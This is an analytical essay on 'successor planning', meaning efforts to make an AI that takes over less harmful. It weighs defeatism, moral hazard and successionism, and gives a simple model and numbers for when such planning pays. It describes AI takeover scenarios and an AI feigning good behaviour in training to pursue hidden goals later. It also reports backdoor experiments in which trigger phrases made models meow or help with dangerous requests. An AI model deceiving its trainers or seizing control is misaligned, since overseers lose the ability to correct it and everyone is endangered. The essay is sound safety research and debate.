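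Safety researchers and their donors are the other group with a reason to relax. Many of them value the far future impartially, meaning they care how much good it contains, not whether humans are the ones who enjoy it. A valuable successor would make up for part of what they fear losing. Forethought's newsletter essay in favor of eventually handing control to AI implies that people should be a little uneasy about efforts to block a handoff soon, since those efforts could prevent it from ever happening. The essay is about giving up control by choice, but it shows how impartial concern for the future can make a person less eager for restraint. Few people hold these values, but a campaign for a halt probably depends on them out of proportion to their number.

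People working on AI safety may also be hard to separate from the people building AI. In the comments under *notes on risk compensation*, one commenter found it hard to tell a safety researcher from a company's leaders by how each would trade safety against capability, because many people in both groups expect enormous benefits from AI. The essay's author disagrees, and thinks that people who care most about the very long run are more likely to work on safety, while people who want amazing results within a few decades are more likely to work on capabilities. If the commenter is right, good news about successors could relax the people building AI as well as some of those trying to stop them.

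### When people think the worst case is softer than it is

The closest published version of the moral hazard objection is about alignment research. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) warn that alignment work can create a false sense of security, so that people skip precautions they would otherwise take. They also describe a "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it but not safe enough for its deployment to benefit society. This valley exists because the developer gets most of the profit but bears only part of the risk.

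Both problems could arise with successors. An AI might be kind enough to make its developer feel less guilty about the risk, even though losing control of the world to it would still be terrible. A false sense of security seems especially likely, since developers can't test how a model would behave when nobody is left to stop it.

Guest and colleagues still consider alignment work extremely valuable and expect that institutions can keep these problems under control. Of the remedies they suggest, licensing applies best here. If a regulator can block any deployment with too high a chance of takeover, the developer's opinion of the successor makes no difference. They also suggest keeping the ability to reverse a bad deployment, but this is less useful because a takeover is by definition lasting.

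Successor planners could also be open about how little they have achieved. A commenter on *notes on risk compensation* similarly suggests that when people greatly overestimate how much a safety project has reduced risk, it is worth correcting them, because otherwise the project may have done harm overall.

### Money and people

Successor planning could weaken the campaign for a halt even if it makes no one less worried. A researcher who leaves that campaign to work on AI personality may want a halt as much as ever, but is no longer working for one. Erler's complaint about the robot proposal was partly about this kind of diversion. Diversion is a separate problem from moral hazard and calls for different remedies. A donor can avoid it by funding successor planning with money that would otherwise have gone to something unrelated, but people could still find the results reassuring.

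Some people already think that too much money goes to research. The forum post *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that when nobody enforces safety standards, only cautious companies adopt the safeguards that researchers produce, which slows them down and lets reckless companies take the lead. The post recommends spending more on lobbying and policy, and cutting research budgets to do so only if necessary. It describes the premise that caution slows a company down as perhaps its weakest, though still likely to be true. Successor planning is even less related to lobbying than safety research is, so anyone who accepts the argument should be even less keen to fund it.

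But most of the people who would do this planning would not otherwise be lobbying. Finnveden's projects need machine learning researchers and philosophers. A comment on the forum post complains that effective altruism, the movement behind much AI safety work, attracts technical people who aren't drawn to policy. If so, successor planning will take most of its staff from other research, some of which overlaps with it. For example, the study of AI personality is among the backup plans and is also one of Finnveden's favorite projects for helping AIs cooperate.

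### How much of a halt the planning is worth

Planning can be worthwhile even if it makes a halt somewhat less likely. A simple model shows how much less likely a halt can become before planning stops being worthwhile. The model is an original illustration with invented numbers. Its letters are unrelated to those used above.

Let *h* be the chance of a halt if nobody plans for successors, and *t* the chance of takeover if there is no halt. Let *b* be the chance that a takeover yields a valuable successor anyway, and *v* the value of such a successor. A future under human control counts as 1 and any other takeover as 0. Without planning, the expected loss compared with certain human control is

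(1 − *h*) × *t* × (1 − *bv*).

Planning raises *b* by *p* and lowers *h* by *d*. The expected loss becomes

(1 − *h* + *d*) × *t* × (1 − *bv* − *pv*).

Planning pays if the second loss is smaller than the first. Since *t* multiplies both, it cancels out, and rearranging gives

(1 − *h* + *d*)*pv* > *d*(1 − *bv*).

The left side is the benefit of planning, which improves the average takeover whenever there is no halt. The right side is the harm from the extra cases without a halt, each a loss of 1 − *bv* if it ends in takeover. Because *t* no longer appears, two people can agree on whether planning is worthwhile even if one puts the chance of takeover at 10 percent and the other at 90.

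With the earlier values of *b* = 0.1, *p* = 0.02 and *v* = 0.5, and a 10 percent chance of a halt, planning is worthwhile only if it lowers that chance by less than about 0.96 percentage points. If the chance of a halt is 50 percent, the limit is about 0.53 points, since there is more to lose and less need for a fallback. The table shows the limit in percentage points for other values of *v*.

| Value of a valuable successor (*v*) | Limit on *d* if *h* = 0.1 | Limit on *d* if *h* = 0.5 |
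|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 1.01 |

The bottom row has the lowest value that would satisfy Christiano's definition of a good successor. The top row might suit someone who cares mostly about human survival but would take a little comfort in a worthy successor. The conclusion becomes extreme when *h* is very low. With *v* at 0.5, anyone who puts the chance of a halt below about 1 percent should favor planning even if planning eliminates that chance.

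Rational relaxation alone would rarely reach these limits. Planning in the main example reduces the gain from preventing a takeover from 0.95 to 0.94, or by about 1 percent. Suppose everyone who might bring about a halt reduces their effort by the same proportion, and the chance of a halt shrinks equally. A 10 percent chance then falls by about 0.11 percentage points, far below the limit of 0.96. A 50 percent chance falls by 0.526 points, just under the limit of 0.532. These figures assume everyone is impartial. The fall will be smaller if most of the pressure for a halt comes from people who simply want to live.

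The result is very different if people are overconfident. Suppose they believe planning has raised the share of valuable successors by 20 percentage points, when the true increase is two. They then think preventing a takeover gains only 0.85, so their effort falls by more than a tenth. A 10 percent chance of a halt drops by 1.05 points, and planning does more harm than good. If the chance was 50 percent, it drops by over five points, about ten times the limit.

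Diversion also counts toward *d*. Suppose 500 people campaigning for a halt together raise its chance by five percentage points, or a hundredth of a point each. If 20 of them leave to plan for successors, the chance falls by 0.2 points. That is acceptable if a valuable successor is worth half as much as human control, but not if it is worth a tenth. The warning effect lowers *d*. If planning alarms governments enough to make a halt more likely overall, *d* is negative and planning is worthwhile whenever it makes a valuable successor more likely.

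The least certain number is *p*. Nobody has shown that developers can influence the character of an AI that has escaped their control, and a clumsy attempt could make *p* negative. The limit on *d* is roughly proportional to *p*, so if *p* is 0.002 rather than 0.02, the acceptable harm from planning to the prospects of a halt is only a tenth as large.

The model also treats all futures under human control as equally good, and all takeovers without a valuable successor as equally bad. The second assumption undervalues Finnveden's plans, which include preventing spite and persuading an AI to spare people, because these would be worth something even if the AI was not a valuable successor. The model also assumes that any halt would work, but even one that collapsed after five years would give researchers time for alignment and successor planning.

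Finally, *t* cancels out only if planning has no effect on alignment. Finnveden hopes that studying AI personality will help researchers find ways to make AIs corrigible, which would lower *t*. But successor planning could also take researchers away from alignment, or make companies less anxious to get it right. In the main example, if the chance of a halt stayed the same, a rise in *t* from 50 percent to a little over 50.5 percent would erase the whole benefit.

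## The charge that planning makes successionism respectable

Defeatism and moral hazard both concern people who dread an AI takeover, whereas the respectability objection concerns people who would welcome humanity's replacement, or at least not mind it. When careful researchers write about which AIs would make good successors, successionists can cite that work to give their view the appearance of serious scholarly support, which it mostly lacks, even if the researchers disagree with them.

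The harm would come through politics and the AI laboratories. In a 2026 interview with Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun said it is hard to make progress on safety policy while prominent voices disagree about whether humans should stay in control. Sun also pointed out that very few people can build the most advanced AI, so their private beliefs may determine what happens to everyone. Successionism could therefore do a lot of damage even if only a few hundred well-placed people believed in it.

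### Who would welcome a successor

The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children" long before today's chatbots. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, quotes him explaining that he is less alarmed than many people because he considers these machines "ourselves in more potent form". On this view humanity doesn't quite end, since its heirs still count as us. The comparison leaves little room for consent, because parents don't get to decide whether their children outlive them.

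Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, also compares AIs to children but is less worried about what happens to humans. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts a *Wall Street Journal* essay in which David A. Price interviewed him. Sutton objected to human control over AIs, asking whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

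Being at peace with an outcome is weaker than hoping for it, but the two are easily confused. Landymore's report on Price's essay is headlined *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, but the article describes people who are "pretty okay" with the prospect.

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, has done the most to turn the attitude into a program. According to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, he defines a "worthy successor" as an entity that exceeds all of humanity in capability, intelligence and ability to survive, and "subsequently" in moral value. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes him to mean that we have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. But Faggella doesn't welcome just any AI, and his January 2026 interview with the NonZero Newsletter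 covered which successions to avoid. One sympathetic reader thinks he is really asking what kind of process should govern the future, without assuming that AIs will take our place.

Elon Musk has compared humanity to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and loads its main software, for twelve years, but his attitude to the comparison has changed. In August 2014 he hoped that we were "not just the biological boot loader" for a digital superintelligence, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recounts. By spring 2025 he wrote that it "increasingly appears" that we are, in a post quoted in The Irish Times' *Elon Musk sees humanity's purpose as a facilitator of superintelligent AI* (2025). On October 5, 2026, he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

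Torres collects the reactions to Musk's post in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, called the post terrifying and concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI read it as a claim that we are building a successor species. But Musk doesn't mention in the post what happens to humanity afterward. The post is compatible with people living happily on Earth while machines explore the galaxy, and also with human extinction. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), Musk is still warning about the risks of AI.

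In the remarks above, none of these four men explains how the rest of us would agree to this. Torres estimates that virtually all of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth do not want a superintelligence to take over. His estimate is rhetorical and doesn't come from a survey, but successionists are surely a tiny minority. Kulveit thinks that because most people want their children to inherit the future, the main ways to bring about a succession are force and trickery.

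Successor planners disagree with successionists. They see the lack of consent as part of what makes a takeover terrible. They also want alignment to succeed, whereas the successionists in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) think it is wrong even to align AIs with human values.

### Why the idea might spread among AI builders

Kulveit asks why successionism would spread, deliberately setting aside whether it is true. He starts with predictive processing, a theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and tries to reduce its errors. A person's own beliefs about the world can also conflict with each other. We feel this conflict as cognitive dissonance, and an idea that relieves it is attractive whether or not it is true.

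People close to AI development, Kulveit argues, feel five tensions of this kind:

- Most of them know the argument that we would struggle to control minds far more powerful than ours, and they are building such minds anyway. Almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story.
- They can see that AI may make human work and creativity obsolete, which is sad even if nobody dies.
- The thought of extinction is dreadful, so people have a strong incentive to play it down or see it differently.
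- People want to be on the winning side of history, which draws them toward whatever seems inevitable.
- Centuries of experience suggest that technological progress makes life better, and warnings about AI clash with that lesson.

He expects the discomfort to grow as advanced AI gets closer, and to be worst among people who know its builders.

In Kulveit's next step, people recombine existing ideas until some combination brings relief. The ideal story would make AI builders the heroes, put them on the right side of history and promise a good future. Many settle for something milder, such as "it's better if the good guys develop AGI". Successionism is a rarer solution, built from several older ideas. One is the misanthropic view that humans are cruel apes who have wrecked the planet, so losing them is less of a tragedy and may even be fair. Another is the expanding moral circle, which can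 lead people who grew up admiring the civil rights movement to see a preference for humans as one more prejudice. A third is destiny, which Kulveit illustrates by quoting the founders of the AI company Mechanize, who wrote that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. He also finds a worship of strength in the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which borrows from the Italian Futurist Filippo Marinetti.

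Chatbots can now spread such ideas themselves. Kulveit argues that a chatbot persona that claims to be conscious can win protection and resources from its users, so these personas tend to multiply where nobody moderates them. Commercial developers discourage these personas because they want products that seem harmless and content to serve.

This explanation is plausible, but Kulveit offers no data on who holds successionist views or what they felt beforehand. One reader of the essay doubts that most successionists ever felt any dread, and thinks they trust progress and so never seriously consider the downside. A survey of engineers at a few AI companies could test the two explanations. If Kulveit is right, successionism should be more common among engineers who take the danger seriously than among those who dismiss it, whereas the reader's explanation implies it should be less common.

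### From a modest claim to a convenient one

Kulveit's most important claim for successor planning is that successionists often use a motte-and-bailey, in which someone holds a bold position but defends a more modest one when challenged. The bold position here is that the forms of succession we are likely to get, if we do nothing to prevent them, are good. The modest one is that some form of succession may happen one day and might even be desirable.

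Successor planners could supply an unusually strong motte. Kulveit complains that successionists tend to skip the hard questions, such as what would make an AI morally valuable. Successor planners are trying to answer that question, and Christiano's 2018 essay argues that some unaligned AIs might be nearly as good as an aligned one. An accelerationist could cite this work as a reputable source for the modest claim. The vocabulary makes borrowing easy, because Christiano's "good successor" and Faggella's "worthy successor" sound interchangeable, though they mean different things. Christiano's test is mainly about what an AI would do with the world and whether it would cooperate, while Faggella's definition starts from power and intelligence and treats moral value as following from them.

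Even Kulveit may have conceded too much by suggesting that a much wiser humanity might eventually choose to hand over some control. A reader warned that successionists would seize on this and say they aren't asking for AI to take over now, only that it probably will one day and "so we should prepare for that". Successor planners describe their own work in almost the same words.

A 2026 series of blog posts against successionism distinguishes two forms of it. "Control successionism" is the view that human judgment should no longer steer the future. "Experiential successionism" is the view that a universe with no humans or other organic life, where only AIs have experiences, would have moral worth and could be better than a human future. Successor planners can reject control successionism outright, but they can reject only part of experiential successionism, because the idea of a valuable successor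 assumes that a world of AIs could have some worth. They can still deny that such a world would be better than a human future, or that anyone should aim for it.

Finnveden hopes that an AI might leave people a small utopia on Earth. In that outcome, humans would lose control of the future but would still be around to enjoy part of it, so someone who quotes that hope in support of a world without people has misread it.

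The gap between the modest claim and the bold one can be very large. Suppose human control is worth 1, and researchers prove that one AI design in fifty would produce a successor worth 0.9 and the other forty-nine would produce nothing of value. The modest claim is then true, but a company that picked a design at random would get, on average, a successor worth 0.018. Christiano guessed that misaligned AI would be worth far more than that, and even he strongly preferred an aligned one. An honest reader of this research will therefore find reasons to reject the bold claim, but the respectability objection is about people who read only the title.

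### Explaining a belief without refuting it

Kulveit believes that successionism is false and dangerous, and that it gives "moral cover for what would otherwise be recognized as evil". But most of his essay is about why people believe it, and he leaves his list of counterarguments to an appendix. Several readers thought this unfair. The AI researcher Richard Ngo called it bad form to psychologize political opponents before answering their arguments. He added that someone could write much the same essay about belief in AI risk, and he saw Kulveit's essay as a new weapon in a fight between two camps. Another reader recalled the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that AI risk appeals to people partly because it makes them feel they have secret, high-stakes insight. That may be true of a few people, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

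The same reader argued that, on one common account of knowledge, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and that careful reasoning about value is such a process. If we assume that people never reach successionism by reasoning, and explain it entirely by the comfort it brings, we could dismiss almost any belief in the same way.

Kulveit answered that he doesn't think most ideas spread by relieving discomfort. People stop at red lights because the rule is useful, and many religions spread because they tell believers to recruit others. He argued that successionism needs a special explanation because it doesn't help anyone predict events, control the physical world or coordinate with other people. He also doubted that its arguments win people over on their merits, because ethics and long-range forecasting are so difficult that a clever person can find profound-sounding reasons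 for nearly any conclusion. As evidence, he said that close to zero philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he had described, and that competent people who examine the arguments see clear mistakes. He conceded to Ngo that more than one example would have been better, and said he had somewhat similar concerns about the ideas of people who expect doom.

This is a fair defense of studying how successionism spreads. It doesn't refute successionism, and Kulveit mostly doesn't claim that it does. But his remark about philosophers considerably strengthens the respectability objection. Casual readers can tell that a literature exists much more easily than they can tell what it concludes. So if successionism looks weak partly because so few philosophers take its side, a body of philosophical work on good successors could make it look stronger, even if every contributor rejected successionism.

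Kulveit's explanation doesn't cover everyone who holds related views. One commenter, who does not work in AI and so has no guilt about that work to relieve, argued from the risk of extinction. If humans have many ways to destroy themselves, we will probably find one before long, with or without advanced AI. A powerful AI would at least be good at protecting itself, so building one makes it more likely that *some* intelligence survives in the solar system. This resembles the insurance argument that Lavazza and Vilaça made for their robots, and it deserves an answer on its merits. An obvious objection is that intelligence can survive without anything valuable surviving. A machine that covered the planets with copies of itself and felt nothing would still count as surviving intelligence. But a critic who makes this objection needs some account of which AIs would be valuable, and that is the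 subject successor planners work on.

### How far the label should stretch

Torres thinks critics who concentrate on successionism are focusing too narrowly. Behind the label, Torres sees a wider ambition to create or become a posthuman species and then let it replace humanity. Successionists would build new beings unrelated to us, while their rivals want to become the new beings by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres's examples include Sam Altman, who signed up with a company that hopes to preserve his brain so that someone can digitize it, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that uploads might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits.

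Someone can accept the first step and reject the second, a position Torres calls the "coexistence view". Torres considers it implausible because superior posthumans would have no use for ordinary people and would have better uses for the resources we consume. That prediction may be sound, but it isn't evidence that people who favor coexistence want our species to die out, since they may simply disagree about what posthumans would do. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out.

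Torres makes a stronger case about language. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres 2025) recounts an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated for a long time over whether the human race should survive. Thiel eventually said yes, then explained that he wanted technology to transform people into immortal beings very different from us. Philosophers' language can be just as misleading. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants of comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. In that sense, an AI could kill everyone alive today without causing human extinction, if it counted as our descendant and mattered as much as we do. Successor planners who write about avoiding extinction should say whether they mean the survival of people or of their replacements.

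If Torres's wider category is the right one, the respectability objection is also not specific to successor planning. Many alignment researchers hope that a safe superintelligence will help people become something more than human. Their work would also lend respectability to replacing humanity, yet few critics of successor planning want to stop alignment research.

Vilaça's dispute with Torres over the robot proposal shows how hard it is for someone who plans for successors to avoid being classed as a successionist. Vilaça answered that planning for a catastrophe is not advocating it, and every successor planner needs some version of that answer. But Torres, who has written a book on human extinction, objected to the proposal anyway. An engineer looking for reassurance will probably read such a proposal less closely than Torres did and interpret it in a way that suits the engineer.

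### What silence would achieve

The respectability objection is that the planners' work will have bad effects even if everything in it is right. The quickest reply is that an idea isn't refuted by its admirers, just as genes are real even though eugenicists admired genetics. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, which doesn't depend on the planners being wrong.

Successor planners also point out that they rank any takeover below human control. This leaves fair-minded readers no good reason to be confused, and it lets the planners correct anyone who quotes them misleadingly. It does less to prevent confusion among people who never open the essays. Putting the ranking in the title would help more than a caveat on the last page, and so would replacing "worthy" with a duller word.

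The more persuasive reply is that silence would leave the question to enthusiasts, who are already discussing it. A specialist essay on decision theory adds almost nothing to their prestige or reach, since Sutton has a Turing Award and Musk's post received more than five million views in its first days. The essay would have more influence among academics and donors, who care more about whether a subject has a serious literature.

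Even successionism's critics have mostly chosen to discuss it publicly. The blogger who separated its two forms admits that giving it attention might backfire, but wrote four posts about it, totaling about 19,000 words. Kulveit warns that some popular defenses of humanity will fail. He thinks people who insist that AI will never be very capable will lose the argument as AI improves, and he considers it unsound to flatly deny that AIs could ever matter morally. Shapiro, who used to believe that humans were a stepping stone to machine life, says the socially acceptable response is to call people like Faggella delusional. He prefers to concede that their arguments are compelling and then explain why he rejects them, which seems more likely to persuade someone who believes what he once did.

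However, this reply doesn't defend all successor planning equally. To answer an enthusiast, a critic needs to know what would make an AI valuable, but doesn't need experiments on whether training on zero-sum games makes models spiteful. Those experiments have to be justified by their practical benefits, but they also give successionists little to work with, since nobody thinks an AI should replace humanity merely because it isn't spiteful. The philosophical work is both the most useful to successionists and the hardest for their opponents to do without. Philosophers could reduce the danger by testing real models against their criteria and publishing the failures alongside the theory. An accelerationist would find it awkward to cite a paper's definition of a good successor if the same paper showed that no existing AI meets it.

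## The reply that planning for failure is ordinary prudence

Defenders of successor planning can accept that it has every drawback its critics describe and still think it is worth doing. Their argument from prudence has four premises:

1. Takeover is likely.
2. Some takeovers would be much worse than others.
3. Work done now can affect which kind happens.
4. The work costs little, either in money or in lost prevention.

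If all four premises are true, some people should be doing this work. The first premise is stronger than it needs to be, since a one-in-ten chance of takeover would be enough if the other three were true.

The defeatism, moral hazard and respectability objections are all objections to premise 4, since each describes a way planning could set back prevention. The defeatism objection also affects premise 1, because planners who destroy confidence in a halt help cause the danger they are preparing for. More evidence that AI is dangerous therefore won't answer these critics, many of whom already believe this. Erler's doubts about the robot proposal were partly about premises 2 and 3, namely whether unconscious successors would be worth much and whether a rogue AI would let anyone create them.

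### How well the premises hold up

Several prominent researchers would accept premise 1. The AI safety researcher Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks humanity probably has less than ten years left. According to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, he hasn't paid into his retirement account for ten years. These are personal judgments, and other people who have thought hard about the risk are more hopeful. *Success without dignity* argues that we have a nontrivial chance of avoiding takeover even if the field of AI safety stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries. But that is compatible with a large chance of takeover, so it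 doesn't refute the prudence argument.

Premise 2 is easiest to accept for the worst outcomes. Someone who doubts that any AI could be a valuable successor can still prefer one that kills people quickly to one that enjoys tormenting them. Other desirable traits are much harder to identify. Stastny (2025), in *Plan B*, a talk on training language models to fail less severely, lists several candidates but is very uncertain which would be good.

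The talk also addresses the question, raised by premise 3, of why developers who can partly shape a misaligned AI can't just align it. Suppose an AI behaves well in training only to pursue some hidden goal later. Almost any long-term goal would give it that motive, so the training doesn't favor one goal over another, and a small influence might determine whether the goal includes hurting others. The AI's hidden reasoning probably also shares some mechanisms with the reasoning that developers can see and train. Because researchers will be looking for lies, an AI might risk lying about only some of its goals, which would leave the rest open to influence.

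Stastny and colleagues tested the idea on language models. They first trained a model to say "MEOW MEOW MEOW" whenever it saw a hidden trigger phrase. Then, without using the trigger, they trained it to write everything in lower case. In one version, the trigger still set off the meowing, but about half the time in lower case. In the main experiment, the trigger made models help with dangerous requests. The researchers trained them to prefer a refusal to a useless answer, and a useless answer to a dangerous one. The most harmful answers were then much rarer when the researchers used the trigger again, whereas ordinary safety training had barely reduced them.

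This is the best evidence so far for premise 3, but it is weak. The trained models became somewhat less likely to refuse harmful requests in general, although their answers were almost never useful. A colleague suggested a control experiment in which the second-best response was a refusal in German. Stastny expected that to work well too, "for a stupid reason", which is that models react very strongly to training on any output they would have been unlikely to produce. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the strangeness of the training data. The models also had a planted trigger and no secret plans, so the experiment doesn't show whether kindness would outlast a takeover.

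The work was cheap because each stage of training used only about 3,000 to 5,000 examples. The part of premise 4 about money is therefore easy to grant, and the serious disagreement is about whether planning for failure reduces prevention.

### What deep pessimism does to the argument

The more likely takeover is, the more likely we are to need a fallback. Pessimism also makes prevention look less rewarding. A project that doubles the odds of avoiding takeover raises the chance of avoiding it from 50 to 67 percent if the odds start at one to one, but only from 1 to 2 percent if they start at one to 99. In the main example of the last section, preventing a takeover gains 0.95 and planning improves the average takeover by 0.01. With those values, the project is worth about 32 times as much as planning to someone who puts the initial chance of avoiding takeover at 50 percent, and slightly less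 than planning to someone who puts it at 1 percent.

But how much a pessimist should doubt premise 3 depends on why they expect takeover. Someone who expects it because governments won't cooperate has no special reason to doubt the premise, while someone who expects it because training can't control what an AI wants should doubt the premise a great deal. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives mostly this technical kind of reason, since it says superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals.

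Suppose a technical pessimist puts the chance of takeover at 90 percent and thinks planning would raise the chance that a successor is valuable by 0.2 percentage points. A colleague puts the chance of takeover at 30 percent, but thinks training works well enough for planning to raise the chance of a valuable successor by three points. If a valuable successor is worth half as much as human control, planning gains 0.0009 of the value of human control by the pessimist's estimates and 0.0045 by the colleague's. The colleague therefore has five times as much reason to plan, despite being far less worried about takeover.

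Desperation can also lead people into bad plans. On April Fools' Day in 2022, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky announced half-jokingly that the institute's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, but that people should work to improve the odds of survival anyway. He measured dignity by the logarithm of those odds, so doubling them earns the same credit whether they start at one to one or one to a million. On this measure, persuading an AI to spare people would count, but a civilization of wise AIs earns nothing if everyone has died first.

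Yudkowsky mainly warned fellow pessimists against convenient assumptions. Someone who believes all is lost unless a certain scheme works may begin to plan as if it will work. He argued that a person could justify making such an assumption at most once, but that people who make one tend to keep making them, and soon they are planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. He thought the resulting schemes were usually harmful, because their inventors could dismiss any criticism by saying we are doomed otherwise.

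Successor planning is open to this mistake because several of its later assumptions are convenient, even though its starting assumption is unwelcome. The plan works only if developers who can't make an AI obedient can still make it kind, the kindness survives the takeover, the planners have chosen the right traits, and an AI company uses their method. If each of these four conditions has a 30 percent chance given the ones before it, the plan has less than a 1 percent chance of working.

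A pessimist may also be too quick to dismiss the remaining chance of a halt. By the break-even condition in the last section, someone who puts that chance below about 1 percent can accept planning that eliminates it. At 5 percent, the acceptable loss is still only about one percentage point, so planning that eliminates the chance would reduce it by about five times the acceptable amount. Nobody can forecast politics well enough to tell a 1 percent chance from a 5 percent one.

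### What the pessimists chose

People who shared Yudkowsky's pessimism disagreed about how to respond to it. One reader of his post said that aiming for dignity was emotionally the same as giving up, while another said the post had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment. Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, found the framing depressing even if humanity is very probably doomed. In card games, outs are the cards that could still win the game for a losing player, who plays to them by acting as though one is coming. Successor planning makes the loss smaller but offers no way to win, so it is not an out in this sense.

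MIRI itself decided to press for a halt to AI development. According to MIRI's history, its leaders had grown pessimistic about alignment research by 2020. After ChatGPT started a much wider discussion of extinction in 2023, they shifted much of their effort to informing the public. In 2025 their staff drafted an international agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set it out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. MIRI now says "the only reasonable response" is to stop AI development altogether until alignment is solved.

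It has not softened since. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (September 2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien gave away copies of the book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". In November, MIRI launched *Do not accept*, a public campaign that presents the dangers of AI as terms and conditions and asks people to refuse them. One term is that we can't stop, because someone else might build it first.

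Some of the people most worried about alignment have put their effort into halting AI development. In 2022, Yudkowsky was nearly as pessimistic about politics as about technology. He expected that if the more careful companies held back, a less careful one would destroy the world perhaps a year later. The release of ChatGPT then made extinction a subject of ordinary politics. Anyone who had given up on a halt in 2022 and worked only on a fallback would have been badly placed to take advantage of that change. This is a good reason not to give up on a halt, but it doesn't show that nobody should have been working on a fallback.

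### Dividing the work

People who think a halt matters most can still want a few people to work on something else. When most effort goes into one strategy, the next person to join it may add less than one of the first few people to work on a neglected strategy. Gruetzemacher (2026) finds extensive work on alignment and prevention but very little on what to do once an AI is operating outside human control. Gruetzemacher's own framework is about containing such an AI and making society more resilient. Even less work exists on what the AI should be like.

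Suppose the benefit of each strategy grows with the logarithm of the number of people working on it, so that every doubling of the workforce adds the same amount. One more person then adds the strategy's importance divided by the number of people already working on it. Suppose also that a halt is 50 times as important as successor planning, and that 500 people work on the halt and five on planning. One more person adds 50/500, or 0.1, to the halt and 1/5, or 0.2, to planning. Planning is the better choice for the next person until it has about ten people, when the two benefits are equal. This reasoning therefore supports only a small field of successor planning.

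This assumes that each extra campaigner achieves less than the one before. In politics, later campaigners often achieve more, because a movement may get nothing until it is large enough to frighten politicians, and then get a great deal. If a halt needs 600 active supporters and has 595, the next five are worth more than anyone else. The first few successor planners might also achieve nothing if premise 3 is false.

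Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, proposes a practical division of labor between prevention and preparation. Jurkovic thinks superintelligence could arrive by early 2028 if nobody slows it down, and that most nontechnical people in AI safety are working on projects that won't produce results in time. Jurkovic wants most of them to spend the next six to twelve months lobbying AI companies and the California government for a pause or a drastic slowdown, while some people keep working on alignment and control in case superintelligence arrives anyway. The proposal also suggests that the campaign for a halt still has room for more people.

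### The need for a united message

The main counterargument is that a public campaign needs its members to agree on what to ask for. Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include a teachers' union, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America, along with groups that campaign for a pause. These organizations disagree about a great deal, but the declaration's text, which the petition page *Say No To Reckless AI* reproduces, describes them as "united by a simple conviction" that AI should serve humanity, not the reverse. It calls human control "non-negotiable" and criticizes an influential fringe that would alter or replace humanity.

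A coalition like this would have trouble explaining why some of its experts were studying which AIs should inherit the world. Opponents could quote the research to suggest that even the campaigners expected to lose. Campaigns also have little room for complications. When MIRI launched *Do not accept*, rcc (2026) complained in *rcc's Shortform* that the accompanying film never defines superintelligence or explains why it would threaten everything we love. A short film with no room for that explanation couldn't also include a second message about gentler takeovers.

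But campaigners can unite behind a demand without all doing the same work. The teachers' union can oppose superintelligence without a view on decision theory, and the philosophers who study it don't need to appear in the film. The conflict is worst when well-known people do both jobs, since a journalist will eventually ask them which outcome they really expect. The campaign's public faces therefore have a good reason to leave successor planning to others.

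Planners may even help the campaign if they report failure honestly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, argues that if nobody can find a good plan even for an aligned superintelligence, it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build one. If successor planners tried hard and found no reliable way to make a takeover tolerable, governments would have a similar reason to stop.

### Ways to plan that do less harm

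Planners can reduce the damage to prevention by choosing work that also helps alignment. Most of the projects in Forethought's *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* (2024), the series that includes Finnveden's backup plans, would be valuable even if aligned AI were guaranteed. Stastny's method is also useful now, since it reduced harmful answers when users tricked models into ignoring their safety training. But the more a project helps alignment, the more likely alignment researchers are to do it anyway, so planners add less by joining in. Donors who fund only such projects will also neglect questions that matter only after a takeover, such as how an AI should treat other civilizations. And if a model fails less badly, a company may advertise it as safe.

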